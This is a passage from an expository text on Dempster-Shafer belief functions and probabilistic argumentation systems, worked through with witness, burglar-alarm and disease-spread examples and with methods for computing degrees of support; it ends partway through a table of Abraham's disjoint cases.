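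When all the evidence supports the same proposition, it can be combined more quickly by adding weights. Shafer defined the weight of a piece of evidence that gives a proposition a belief of p as −log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 10, Betty's report has a weight of 1, and Betty's and Sally's reports together have a weight of 2, which gives a combined belief of 1 − 10^(−2) = 0.99.

Dempster's rule can also account for the possibility that a dog misled both women. If even a reliable witness could have mistaken a dog for a burglar, their reports give a belief of 0.99 that there was a burglar or a dog. If separate evidence gives a belief of 0.6 that there was no dog, the belief that there was a burglar is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. Applying the rule directly to the two reports of a burglar would give 0.99.

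### Two clues that prove nothing separately

Shafer used the same rule on the two rooms of his Kansas house. He gave each clue a score for how strongly it supported what it pointed to:

| Clue | Supports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the partition | It was once an outside wall | 0.80 |
| Concrete under the partition | It stands on the concrete floor | 0.98 |
| Weak footing under the oak floor | The oak room was not built first with an outside wall that has since gone | 0.50 |
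| Stubs in the attic | The concrete room is older, and the partition was once an outside wall or stands on the concrete floor | 0.80 |
| Neighbour's story | The concrete room is older | 0.08 |

Neither of the first two clues alone shows which room is older. But Shafer had ruled out the possibility that the oak room came first and the partition was both an outside wall and on the concrete floor. The two clues together therefore prove that the concrete room is older, with probability 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. The concrete and the weak footing also prove it together, and the last two clues can each prove it alone.

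The five clues can each be good or bad evidence, which makes 32 combinations. The proof fails only if the attic stubs and the neighbour are both bad evidence and neither pair works. The probability of that is

0.20 × 0.92 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.022

So the belief that the concrete room is older is 0.978, and nothing supports the oak room being older. Shafer's Bayesian analysis led to the same conclusion, but he had to give prior probabilities to seven possibilities, whereas the Dempster-Shafer analysis needed five scores. Those scores are still judgements, and the result depends heavily on the 0.98 for the concrete.

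### Bayes' rule inside Dempster's

Conditioning a probability on something you have learned for certain is a special case of Dempster's rule. Take the example in which 10 nights in 100 are stormy. The four combinations of weather and limb have these probabilities:

| | A limb falls | No limb falls |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| No storm | 0.01 | 0.89 |

If you learn that there was a storm, you combine this distribution with a mass function that puts 1 on "storm". The 0.90 in the bottom row becomes conflict. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.10 gives a fallen limb a belief of 0.4, the same value that Bayesian conditioning gives.

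The same operation works when the beliefs are not probabilities. Suppose Alice turns out to have a perfect alibi. The witness cannot have recognised her, so we drop the 0.5. If the witness saw a woman, it was Carol, so the 0.3 moves to her. The 0.2 moves to {Bob, Carol}. After rescaling, the belief that Carol did it is 0.6, although nobody named her.

What if you do know how often limbs fall on cars? Denœux gives the formula for combining any mass function with a probability distribution: multiply the probability of each answer by its plausibility, and rescale. With a prior of 0.05, Betty's report gives

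0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.345

A Bayesian gets the same answer by setting q to 1, which assumes that an unreliable Betty would have reported a fallen limb whether or not one had fallen. With q at 0.5, the Bayesian answer was 0.50. The Dempster-Shafer theorist never had to state a value for q, but a critic can fairly say that the calculation implies a value of 1.

Neither kind of conditioning is reliable if someone has chosen what to tell you in a biased way. Shafer showed this with a well-known puzzle in which Art is one of three prisoners, each with a one-third chance of execution. A guard, who is not allowed to tell Art's fate to him, agrees to name one of the other two who will go free. If Art removes that man from the frame and rescales, his own chance of execution rises to one half. The same would happen whichever name he heard, so the result cannot be right.

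A Bayesian can correct the calculation by including how the guard chooses which name to give. If the guard picks a name at random when Art is to die, Art's chance of dying stays at one third. Shafer noted that Art may not know how the guard chooses, and concluded that Bayesian conditioning and Dempster's rule both need a judgement, from outside the mathematics, that the evidence has reached you without systematic bias.

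### One calculus, three readings

Smets (2000) complained that the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" covers several different models, and he blamed this ambiguity for most of the confusion and errors in the literature. Dempster, Shafer and Smets used nearly the same mathematics but interpreted the numbers differently.

Dempster gave each proposition a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability that must go to the proposition, and the upper is the most that could. In a 2008 paper, he used three numbers instead, with p for the probability in favor of the proposition, q for the probability against it and r for the probability of "don't know". After Betty reports that a limb fell, that proposition gets p = 0.9, q = 0 and r = 0.1.

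Shafer wanted to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and use "belief" for the support that evidence gives. For him, a belief of 0.9 means that the evidence is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 90 percent of the time. When the psychologist Amos Tversky asked whether Shafer's rules described how people think or how they should think, he answered that they did neither. He considered Bayesian and belief-function analyses to be two kinds of argument, either of which might be persuasive or useful in a given case. Shafer had chosen the name "belief function" to distinguish his numbers from bounds on probabilities, and he was disappointed that the debate about bounds continued.

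Philippe Smets, a Belgian doctor and statistician, developed the transferable belief model around 1990. It takes degrees of belief as basic rather than deriving them from probabilities for another question. When you learn something new, mass moves from each set to the part of it that is still possible, as it moved from the two women to Carol. You convert the beliefs into probabilities, which Smets called pignistic, only when you have to make a decision.

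Smets also allowed mass to stay on the empty set. If Betty and Sally contradict each other, his version leaves 0.81 on the empty set, 0.09 on each answer and 0.01 on the whole frame. The belief that a limb fell is then 0.09, instead of the 0.474 that rescaling gives. Keeping the 0.81 preserves a measure of how much the evidence conflicts, which rescaling erases. One explanation for this mass is that the frame omits the true answer. Pichon interprets it more broadly as a sign that some assumption behind the model is wrong, and recommends leaving it in place when it is unclear which assumption to revise.

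Shafer denied that his version assumes a complete frame, since anyone who worries about a missing answer can add it. Suppose the frame also contains "a limb grazed the car on its way down", which a reliable witness might describe either way. The 0.81 then goes to that answer, and there is no conflict to remove. More basically, he objected to separating belief functions from probability. Without examples such as the partly reliable witness, he saw nothing to measure actual evidence against and no reason to prefer these rules of combination to others. That seems right as far as it goes, because someone who says "my belief is 0.9" should be able to explain how 0.8 would have differed. However, Smets sometimes used known frequencies to set his numbers, so he and Shafer were closer in practice than their principles suggest.

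### Learning from data without a prior

Dempster's original problem was statistical. For a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads, his method treats each toss as if a device had drawn a random number u between 0 and 1, and the coin had landed heads whenever u was no greater than θ. If you see heads, you know that θ is at least u. You do not know u, but you still believe it was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

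Suppose the coin lands heads once and tails once. Then θ lies between the u for the head and the u for the tail. In half of all cases the first u is larger than the second, so no θ fits, and you discard those cases and rescale. The belief that the coin favours heads (θ above 0.5) is the probability that both u's are above 0.5, which is 0.25. The plausibility is 0.75. A Bayesian who starts with every value of θ equally likely gets a probability of 0.5.

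Shafer's 1976 book has a simpler method. It makes the plausibility of each value of θ proportional to its likelihood, scaled so that the value that fits the data best has plausibility 1. For one head and one tail, the plausibility of θ is 4θ(1 − θ). Values just above and just below 0.5 have plausibility close to 1, so the belief that the coin favours heads is 0 and the plausibility is 1. But if you apply this method to each toss separately and combine the results with Dempster's rule, you get a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.75 again. As Denœux explains, Shafer later rejected the method because of this kind of inconsistency. Denœux's solution is a more general theory in which evidence can be fuzzy as well as uncertain, and likelihoods combine by a different rule.

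Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, surveys this work and finds a serious objection to each of the main approaches. Dempster's approach needs no prior and agrees with Bayesian inference when there is one. But it often requires heavy simulation, and it depends on an unobservable variable like u. The same statistical model can arise from different variables of this kind, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. Cuzzolin thinks that Kohlas and Monney's version, the theory of hints, has the same problem. Later researchers made Dempster's conclusions more cautious by adding uncertainty about u, which in his view only adds another arbitrary choice.

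The likelihood method produces only nested focal sets, each inside the next, so it uses just a small part of the theory. Larry Wasserman's approach uses belief functions to define a set of priors and updates each of them by Bayes' theorem. Cuzzolin considers it sound but says it has not been widely adopted and does not fit with Dempster's rule. He is more hopeful about methods that tie degrees of belief to confidence intervals, which cover the true value in a known share of repeated samples. These methods too require the researcher to choose a construction.

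Cuzzolin prefers his own proposal, which replaces the ordinary likelihood with a belief function over the possible data for each value of θ. It needs no hidden variable and can handle imprecise observations, such as a toss that someone only partly saw. He also agrees with Shafer's 1982 view that belief functions are most useful for problems with partial evidence and no simple statistical model. Betty's report is such a problem, unlike a long series of coin tosses.

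## Probabilistic argumentation as logic with uncertain assumptions

Betty's report consists of a rule, that if she is reliable then a limb fell, and a probability that she is reliable. Jürg Kohlas, Paul-André Monney, Rolf Haenni and Norbert Lehmann developed a general method from these two parts. All the uncertainty is in assumptions with known probabilities, such as Betty's reliability.

Argumentation systems leave the rules of logic unchanged, whereas other formal systems in which new information can overturn a conclusion usually change what counts as a valid inference. In *Embedding Default Logic in Propositional Argumentation Systems*, Berzati, Anrig and Kohlas consider this the major difference between their approach and the others.

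### Writing evidence as formulas

This section also uses ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". The formula a → v means the same as the clause ¬a ∨ v. In the table, a and *rel* are assumptions, and φ stands for whatever a source reports.

| Type of evidence | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | v | There was a storm. |
| Rule | v → w | If there was a storm, a limb fell. |
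| Uncertain fact | a → v | If the forecast was right, there was a storm. |
| Uncertain rule | a ∧ v → w | If the tree was weak and there was a storm, a limb fell. |
| Source who may be incompetent | rel → φ | If Betty is reliable, what she says is true. |
| Source who may be lying | rel ↔ φ | What Betty says is true if she is reliable and false if she is not. |

The first four patterns come from *Use of Rapid Probabilistic Argumentation for Ranking on Large Complex Networks* (Cetin and Bingol, 2008), and the last two come from *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008). Nothing follows from an uncertain fact if its assumption is false.

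The same is true of an incompetent source, but not of a liar. If Betty always says the opposite of the truth when she is unreliable, her report proves that a limb fell with probability 0.9 and that none fell with probability 0.1. If Sally is the same and also reports a fallen limb, either both are telling the truth (0.81) or both are lying (0.01). The probability that a limb fell is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the probability that none fell is about 0.012. With two incompetent witnesses, the reports proved that a limb fell with probability 0.99 and that none fell with probability 0.

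A source can also be both incompetent and dishonest. Haenni and colleagues write this as comp → (hon ↔ φ), where *comp* means that the source is competent, *hon* that it is honest, and φ is its statement. If *comp* and *hon* are independent and have probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, φ is provably true with probability 0.6 and provably false with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the source is incompetent and you learn nothing about φ.

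### Scenarios, arguments and degrees of support

Haenni and colleagues define a probabilistic argumentation system as a list of five things, (V, L, Φ, W, P):

- V is the set of propositional symbols.
- L is the language, which contains every formula you can build from those symbols.
- Φ is the knowledge base, a set of formulas that you accept as true.
- W is the set of symbols in V that serve as assumptions.
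- P gives a probability to every way of assigning true or false to the assumptions.

Each such assignment is a scenario, so n assumptions produce 2^n scenarios. Kohlas and Monney required the assumptions to be independent, so a scenario's probability is the product of the probability of each true assumption and 1 minus the probability of each false one. The later definition allows any probability distribution over the assumptions, including one defined by a Bayesian network.

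An argument for a hypothesis h is a conjunction of assumptions, or negated assumptions, that is consistent with the knowledge base and together with it entails h. An argument for ¬h is a counter-argument. A contradiction is a conjunction that is inconsistent with the knowledge base. Together with the knowledge base, a contradiction entails everything, including h, so it does not count as support for h. Kohlas and Monney therefore use the term quasi-support for any conjunction that together with the knowledge base entails h, whether it is an argument or a contradiction.

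Quasi-supports are useful because it is easier to count all the scenarios that entail h and remove the contradictory ones afterwards. Write ⊥ for a statement that is always false. Let sp′(h) be the total probability of the scenarios that entail h, including contradictory ones, and let sp′(⊥) be the total probability of the contradictory scenarios alone. The difference sp′(h) − sp′(⊥) is the probability of the scenarios that really prove h. But you accept the knowledge base as true, so the true scenario cannot be a contradictory one. The scenarios that are left have a total probability of 1 − sp′(⊥), and conditioning on them gives the degree of support:

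sp(h) = ( sp′(h) − sp′(⊥) ) / ( 1 − sp′(⊥) )

The degree of possibility is 1 − sp(¬h).

Haenni and colleagues work through an example with four independent assumptions. The letters are theirs, but suppose that x means there was a storm, y that the tree was rotten and z that a limb fell:

- a1 ∧ a2 → x, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2
- a3 → y, with probability 0.5
- x ∨ y → z
- a4 → ¬z, with probability 0.1

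There are two ways to prove that a limb fell. Either a1 and a2 are both true, or a3 is. The probability of at least one of these is 0.14 + 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.57. The only counter-argument is a4. Scenarios that prove both z and ¬z are contradictory, and their total probability is 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057. Excluding them leaves 1 − 0.057 = 0.943. The support for a fallen limb is therefore (0.57 − 0.057)/0.943 = 0.544. The support for no fallen limb is (0.1 − 0.057)/0.943 = 0.046, so the possibility that one fell is 0.954.

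Smets (2013), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, compares Kohlas and Monney's work to theories of the "probability of provability" that other researchers put forward in the 1980s. A degree of support is, by definition, a probability of provability. In the example, the evidence proves z with probability 0.544, proves ¬z with probability 0.046 and proves neither with probability 0.410. These three probabilities add up to 1, but the supports for z and ¬z alone do not.

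The results depend heavily on how you describe the sources. In another of their examples, three sources make one statement each. Suppose the first reports a storm, the second says that if there was a storm, a limb fell, and the third says the car is undamaged if and only if no limb fell. Their probabilities of being reliable are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. If unreliable sources are incompetent, the support for an undamaged car is 0 and the possibility is 0.811. If they are liars, the support is 0.476 and the possibility is 0.755. Knowing that someone lies is informative because you can believe the opposite of what they say.

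### A burglar alarm with no burglary rate

Kohlas and Monney's burglar alarm has two independent assumptions: a1, that the system works (0.95), and a2, that something else that could set it off is present (0.01). There are three rules:

- burglary ∧ a1 → alarm
- a2 ∧ a1 → alarm
- ¬burglary ∧ ¬a2 → ¬alarm

*Burglary* is not an assumption, so it has no probability. What each scenario proves depends on whether you hear the alarm:

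| System works (a1) | Other cause (a2) | Probability | If the alarm sounds | If the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.0095 | Nothing about a burglary | Contradiction |
| Yes | No | 0.9405 | Burglary | No burglary |
| No | Yes | 0.0005 | Nothing about a burglary | Nothing about a burglary |
| No | No | 0.0495 | Burglary | Nothing about a burglary |

If the alarm sounds, there must have been a burglar or another cause, by the third rule. Burglary is therefore provable in both scenarios without another cause, so its support is 0.9405 + 0.0495 = 0.99. No scenario proves that there was no burglary, so the possibility of a burglary is 1.

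If the alarm is silent, the scenario in the first row is impossible, because a working system would have responded to the other cause. The assumption a1 is a quasi-support for "no burglary", with probability 0.95, but this includes the contradictory 0.0095. The support for "no burglary" is then

(0.95 − 0.0095) / (1 − 0.0095) = 0.9495

Nothing supports a burglary, and its possibility is about 0.05. The silence also lowers the probability of another cause from 0.01 to 0.0005.

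These answers don't require a burglary rate, though adding one as another assumption could change them greatly. They also depend on how the rules treat a broken alarm. The third rule implies that even a broken alarm never goes off for no reason. If a broken alarm might do so, the rule should apply only to a working system, which you can express by adding a1 to its conditions. A sounding alarm then supports a burglary to degree 0.9405 instead of 0.99. If a broken alarm is always silent, you can add the rule ¬a1 → ¬alarm. This makes the last two rows contradictory when the alarm sounds, and the support is (0.9905 − 0.05)/0.95, which is 0.99 again.

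### From scenarios to belief functions and back

Each scenario allows the possible worlds in which it and the knowledge base are both true. This mapping from scenarios to sets of worlds is Dempster's multivalued mapping, with scenarios as the states of the evidence. Once you remove the scenarios that contradict the knowledge base and rescale the remaining probabilities, support is belief and possibility is plausibility. When the alarm sounds, for example, {burglary} has a mass of 0.99 and {burglary, no burglary} has a mass of 0.01.

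Kohlas and Monney call the whole structure a hint. *Support and Plausibility Degrees in Generalized Functional Models* (2013) explains that a hint always produces a belief function.

You can also translate in the other direction. The witness to the burglary by Alice, Bob or Carol gave masses of 0.5 to {Alice}, 0.3 to {Alice, Carol} and 0.2 to all three. Two independent assumptions are enough to represent this. Let a1 have probability 0.5 and a2 have probability 0.6, and put three statements in the knowledge base:

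- Exactly one of Alice, Bob and Carol did it.
- a1 → Alice
- a2 → (Alice ∨ Carol)

If a1 is true, which has probability 0.5, Alice did it. If a1 is false and a2 is true, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, one of the women did it. If both are false, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, it could be anyone. The probability of a2 is 0.6 because the mass of 0.3 on the two women is 60% of the 0.5 left after Alice. A similar procedure works for any mass function. You take the focal sets in order and give each one an assumption whose probability is its share of the remaining mass. Each rule should apply only when the earlier assumptions are false, although that makes no difference in this example.

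Dempster's rule then amounts to putting two knowledge bases together. Suppose a second witness says that Bob did it and is reliable with probability 0.5, independently of the first. This adds an assumption a3 and the rule a3 → Bob. Every scenario of the combined system pairs a scenario for the first witness with one for the second:

| First witness's evidence | Second witness reliable | Second witness unreliable |
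|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.5) | Contradiction, 0.25 | Alice, 0.25 |
| Alice or Carol (0.3) | Contradiction, 0.15 | Alice or Carol, 0.15 |
| Anyone (0.2) | Bob, 0.10 | Anyone, 0.10 |

Dropping the 0.40 probability of contradiction and dividing by the remaining 0.60 gives a support of 0.667 for a woman and 0.167 for Bob, the same values as Dempster's rule. Kohlas (2018), in *Probabilistic Argumentation and Information Algebras of Probability Potentials on Families of Compatible Frames*, points out that many joint distributions are consistent with the probabilities in two separate systems. Independence is the simplest choice, but it needs to be justified in each case.

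Although the mathematics is the same, Haenni and colleagues say that Dempster's rule has almost no relevance in their theory because it is not one of the theory's central concepts. You combine evidence just by adding formulas to the knowledge base. This is an advantage when two pieces of evidence share an assumption. In the earlier example, a dog might have misled both Betty and Sally, and the probability that there was no dog was 0.6. Each report on its own supports a burglar to degree 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If you turn the reports into separate belief functions and combine them with Dempster's rule, you get 1 − 0.46², or about 0.79. That is too high, because it treats the possibility of a dog as two independent risks. In a knowledge base, *no dog* is a single symbol that appears in both rules, which gives the correct 0.59. A user of Dempster's rule has to notice the problem and treat the dog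 separately, as Shafer did.

In *Probabilistic argumentation systems*, Haenni and Lehmann (2003) gave a general method for translating argumentation systems into Dempster-Shafer theory. They thought the two could help each other, because logic is a convenient language for describing evidence and Dempster-Shafer theory has efficient methods of calculation.

### Logic and probability as extreme cases

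In *Towards a Unifying Theory of Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Haenni (2005) claimed that logic and probability are "two opposite extreme cases" of probabilistic argumentation. They differ in how many of the symbols are assumptions.

If no symbols are assumptions, there is only one scenario, which assumes nothing. The support for h is then 1 if the knowledge base entails h and 0 otherwise, as in logic. If every symbol is an assumption, each scenario describes a complete possible world, in which h is either true or false, so support and possibility both equal the ordinary conditional probability P(h | Φ).

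You can move from one extreme to the other with Betty. Let *report* mean that she says a limb fell, and let *invents* mean that she would say so if she were unreliable, whatever had happened to the car. The knowledge base contains the fact *report* and two rules:

- reliable → (report ↔ limb)
- ¬reliable → (report ↔ invents)

Now give probabilities to more and more of the symbols, assuming independence:

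| Symbols with a probability | Support for *limb* | Possibility of *limb* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| *reliable* (0.9) | 0.9 | 1 |
| *reliable* (0.9), *invents* (0.5) | 0.947 | 1 |
| *reliable* (0.9), *invents* (0.5), *limb* (0.05) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row is the Dempster-Shafer answer. In the third, the scenario in which Betty is unreliable but would not have invented the story contradicts her report. Removing it raises the support to 0.9/0.95. The last row is the Bayesian answer from before, with the same prior and with q at 0.5. (*Report* does not need a probability of its own, because the other three symbols determine whether it is true.)

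Haenni is right about the mathematics, but probability theory already includes logic in one sense, since anything that follows from premises with probability 1 also has probability 1. His theory adds the middle rows of the table, where some symbols have probabilities and others do not. A Bayesian can accept the whole table and still say that a rational person should use the last row. The table also shows that adding a probability can lower a high support, in this case from 0.947 to 0.50.

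### Why new evidence can lower support

In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a proof. If the knowledge base entails h in some scenario, it still does after you add another formula, so sp′(h) never falls. If there are no contradictions, sp(h) equals sp′(h) and cannot fall either. Cetin and Bingol give an example in which an assumption with probability 0.6 proves v directly. Adding a second proof of v, which requires two more assumptions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, raises the support from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.624.

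But new evidence can also create contradictions, which remove scenarios that used to count as proofs. In the burglary case, the first witness alone supported "a woman did it" to degree 0.8. The second witness, who named Bob, left the quasi-support at 0.8 but made half of it contradictory, so the degree of support fell to (0.8 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.667.

Contradictions do not always lower support. When new evidence rules out some scenarios without adding any proofs of h, the support for h falls if the share of scenarios that proved h was larger among those excluded than among all scenarios. All the scenarios that the second witness excluded had proved that a woman did it, compared with 80 percent of scenarios overall, so the support for that conclusion fell.

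When two witnesses contradict each other, as Betty and Sally did, both lose credibility, but not always equally. In an example from Straßer and Michajlova (2023), *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, one witness tells the truth in two thirds of cases and the other in three quarters. Their contradiction lowers the support for the first witness's statement from 2/3 to 1/3, and for the second's from 3/4 to 1/2.

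The same reasoning affects what should count as an argument. If Betty says a limb fell and Sally says none did, "Betty is reliable" is consistent with the knowledge base and proves that a limb fell. But it becomes contradictory if you add that Sally is reliable too. Berzati and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an argument must stay consistent whatever other assumptions you add. Under this definition, the argument is "Betty is reliable and Sally is not". The degree of support is the same under both definitions, because it is calculated from complete scenarios, in which every assumption is already set to true or false.

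Berzati and colleagues also show that this kind of system can reproduce default logic, which draws conclusions that hold unless something shows otherwise. For example, they translate the default "if Betty reports a fallen limb, and it is consistent to believe her, conclude that a limb fell" into three rules, each with its own assumption: a1 → ¬report, a2 → limb and a3 → limb. If a1 contradicts the knowledge base, Betty must have made the report. If a2 does not contradict it, a limb may have fallen. When both conditions hold, you add a3 and conclude that a limb fell. If you later see that the car is untouched, a2 becomes contradictory and the default no longer applies. Every step is a consistency test in classical logic, and the translation does not use probabilities.

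### Arguments that attack each other

"Probabilistic argumentation" is also the name of a different line of research, which builds on a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. In Dung's theory, arguments are points in a diagram, and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. The arrows alone, and not the content of the arguments, determine which sets of arguments a person can accept together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and the set must defend its members by attacking whatever attacks them.

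Later researchers gave each argument in the diagram a probability. For some, this is the probability that the argument belongs in the diagram. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) instead uses the probability for a person's belief that the argument is justifiable, meaning that its premises and the step to its conclusion are both valid. In either case, someone has to supply a number for each argument. In the theory of Kohlas and Haenni, the numbers belong to the assumptions, and you derive the arguments and the conflicts between them from the knowledge base. Berzati and colleagues said that their framework and one in the other tradition had only the word "argumentation" in common.

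Straßer and Michajlova take the knowledge base and the probabilities from Haenni and use Dung's theory to choose between conflicting arguments. In their version, an argument is a set of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. Its degree of support is the probability of those assumptions, and its degree of possibility is the probability that the conclusion is not ruled out. They calculate both after removing contradictory scenarios. If the probabilities are known only within limits, Straßer and Michajlova take the lowest value for support and the highest for possibility.

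They use both support and possibility to measure the strength of an argument. Suppose the probability of a COVID wave in autumn is 0.7. One conference will be partly online if there is a wave, and might be even if there isn't. A second will be partly online if and only if there is a wave. The argument that the conference will be partly online has a support of 0.7 in both cases, but its possibility is 1 for the first conference and 0.7 for the second. Averaging support and possibility gives strengths of 0.85 and 0.7, so the argument about the first conference is stronger. Another of their measures penalises imprecision by multiplying the average by 1 minus the gap between support and possibility. This gives 0.595 and 0.7, so the argument about the second conference is stronger.

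An argument can attack another if it is at least as strong and contradicts the other's conclusion or assumptions. One problem with accepting only arguments whose strength is above a threshold, such as 0.5, is that weak arguments can deserve another look. In a murder case, one witness says the suspect was in his home town, another says he was at the scene of the crime, and a third, less reliable witness says he was in a pub in the home town. The argument for the pub falls below the threshold. But the argument for the home town defeats the one for the scene of the crime, which was the only argument against the pub, so a detective might reasonably accept the pub as a hypothesis to investigate.

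A threshold can also accept too many claims. Suppose exactly one of Alice, Bob and Carol is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. Then each is innocent with probability 2/3, but accepting all three claims of innocence means that nobody did it. Dung's theory does not prevent this by itself, because no two of the claims conflict. If Bob and Carol are both innocent, Alice must be guilty, but that argument has a strength of only 1/3 and is too weak to attack the claim that she is innocent.

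Straßer and Michajlova solve this by adding hyper-arguments, which are groups of arguments that can attack as a unit, whatever their strength. If you accept the arguments that Bob and Carol are innocent, together they now rule out accepting that Alice is innocent too. Straßer and Michajlova prove that the conclusions of an acceptable set are then always consistent. However, you may be unable to draw an obvious inference. For example, you can accept that Bob and Carol are innocent without being able to accept that Alice is guilty, because the stronger argument for her innocence still defeats the argument against her.

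They also asked 42 philosophy students to rate the strength of arguments about balls in an urn and about a medical investigation. Over all the questions, the average of support and possibility predicted the ratings well, but the ratings were closer to the middle of the scale. The students gave 0.58 to arguments with a support of 1/3 and a possibility of 1, where the average is 0.67, and 0.29 to arguments with a support of 0 and a possibility of 1/3, where it is 0.17. Ratings also varied with context. Arguments of one logical form, with exact probabilities, scored 0.45 when they were about the urn and 0.32 when they were about medicine, although they have the same strength under the theory. The study was small, and the students marked a scale without numbers, so it is only weak evidence for any particular formula.

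## How degrees of support are computed from independent assumptions

Kohlas and Monney's burglar alarm example has two assumptions and therefore four scenarios, which fit in a small table. Each further assumption doubles the number of scenarios. With 60 assumptions, a computer that checked a billion scenarios a second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

Kohlas and Monney avoid this by first using logic to find the shortest conjunctions of assumptions that prove the hypothesis, and then calculating the probability that at least one of these conjunctions is true.

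If n assumptions are independent, their n probabilities determine the probabilities of all 2^n scenarios, and the probability of a conjunction of distinct assumptions is the product of their probabilities. If a2 has probability 0.3 and a3 has probability 0.2, then a2 ∧ a3 has probability 0.06, however many other assumptions there are.

### Finding the minimal quasi-supports

A quasi-support is minimal if it no longer proves the hypothesis once you remove any part of it. You can ignore the non-minimal ones. For example, if a1 is a quasi-support, you don't need a1 ∧ a2, because a1 is true whenever a1 ∧ a2 is.

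The method is a kind of proof by contradiction. You add the negation of the hypothesis h to the knowledge base and look for implied clauses that contain only assumptions. If you find ¬a2 ∨ ¬a3, then a2 and a3 cannot both be true when h is false, so a2 ∧ a3 proves h.

Take the example from Cetin and Bingol in which v1 had a support of 0.624. Its rules are a1 → v1, a2 → v2 and v2 → (a3 → v1). Written as clauses, with the negated hypothesis added, they are:

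1. ¬a1 ∨ v1
2. ¬a2 ∨ v2
3. ¬v2 ∨ ¬a3 ∨ v1
4. ¬v1

The rule of inference is resolution. If one clause contains a symbol and another contains its negation, you may delete both and join what is left:

5. ¬a1 (from 1 and 4)
6. ¬v2 ∨ ¬a3 (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬a2 ∨ ¬a3 (from 2 and 6)

Clauses 5 and 7 contain only assumptions. Their negations, a1 and a2 ∧ a3, are the minimal quasi-supports of v1.

To find the contradictions, you do the same without adding ¬h. For example, when the burglar alarm is silent, the rule a2 ∧ a1 → alarm becomes ¬a2 ∨ ¬a1, so a1 ∧ a2 is a contradiction. The rule burglary ∧ a1 → alarm becomes ¬burglary ∨ ¬a1. To test the hypothesis ¬burglary, you add *burglary* and get ¬a1, so a1 is a minimal quasi-support. The contradiction a1 ∧ a2 is not a minimal quasi-support because it contains a1. You therefore need a separate list of contradictions to know how much probability to remove.

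Kohlas and Monney suggest updating that list whenever a new fact arrives, and searching for quasi-supports only when someone asks about a hypothesis. If you expect many questions, you could instead work out in advance every minimal clause that follows from the knowledge base. Any question about a single clause is then easy to answer, but there may be a huge number to store.

AI programs called assumption-based truth maintenance systems already did much of this in the 1980s. They label each proposition with the minimal consistent sets of assumptions that prove it, and keep a list of "nogoods", the sets that lead to a contradiction. When a rule is added, the system updates only the labels that the rule affects. For example, if v2 has the label {a2} and you add the rule v2 ∧ a3 → v1, the system adds {a2, a3} to the label of v1.

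These programs could identify which assumptions supported a conclusion but not how strongly. Provan's 1989 conference paper, *A Logical Interpretation of Dempster-Shafer Theory, with Application to Visual Recognition* (Provan, 2013), showed how to compute Dempster-Shafer beliefs from the labels. In one of its examples, three assumptions with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 are incompatible, so the nogood they form has a probability of 0.16. The belief in a proposition that depends only on the first assumption then falls from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.40.

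### Adding arguments that overlap

The probability of a1 is 0.6, and the probability of a2 ∧ a3 is 0.06. Their sum, 0.66, is too high because it double-counts the scenarios in which all three assumptions are true. Subtracting this overlap gives 0.6 + 0.06 − 0.036 = 0.624.

This is the simplest case of the inclusion-exclusion formula. For conjunctions f1 to fr,

P(f1 ∨ f2 ∨ … ∨ fr) = S1 − S2 + S3 − … ± Sr

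S1 is the sum of the conjunctions' separate probabilities, S2 is the sum of the probabilities that each pair is true together, S3 does the same for each group of three, and so on. For r conjunctions, the formula has 2^r − 1 terms, which is more than a million when r is 20. Stopping early still gives a bound, which is an upper bound if the last sum included was added and a lower bound if it was subtracted.

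Alternatively, you can rewrite the conjunctions so that no two can be true together, then add their probabilities. The earlier calculation of 0.624 did this by replacing a2 ∧ a3 with ¬a1 ∧ a2 ∧ a3.

J. A. Abraham published a systematic way to do this in 1979 for engineers who wanted to know how likely a network was to keep working when its parts could fail. The problem is the same one, with assumptions in place of parts. You take each conjunction in turn and compare it with all the earlier ones:

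- If one contains an assumption and the other contains its negation, they cannot both be true, so you change nothing.
- Otherwise, list the parts of the earlier conjunction that are missing from the current one, x1 to xs. Replace the current one with s pieces. Add ¬x1 to the first piece, x1 ∧ ¬x2 to the second, x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 to the third, and so on.
- If nothing is missing, drop the current conjunction, because the earlier one already covers it.

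### A case that is easy to miss

Cetin and Bingol also calculate a degree of support for a small network, and their mistake shows why a systematic method is useful. In one interpretation, the network represents the spread of a disease among three people. Each person has a 0.3 probability of catching it from outside the group (a1, a2 and a3). Person 2 can infect person 1 (l21) or person 3 (l23), and person 3 can infect person 1 (l31). Each link works with probability 0.5.

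There are four minimal arguments that person 1 gets the disease: a1, a2 ∧ l21, a2 ∧ l23 ∧ l31, and a3 ∧ l31. Abraham's method turns them into five cases that exclude one another:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| a1 | 0.3000 |
| ¬a1 ∧ a2 ∧ l21 | 0.1050 |
| ¬a1 ∧ a2 ∧ ¬l21 ∧ l23 ∧ l31 | 0.0263 |
| ¬a1 ∧ ¬a2 ∧ a3 ∧ l31 | 0.0735 |
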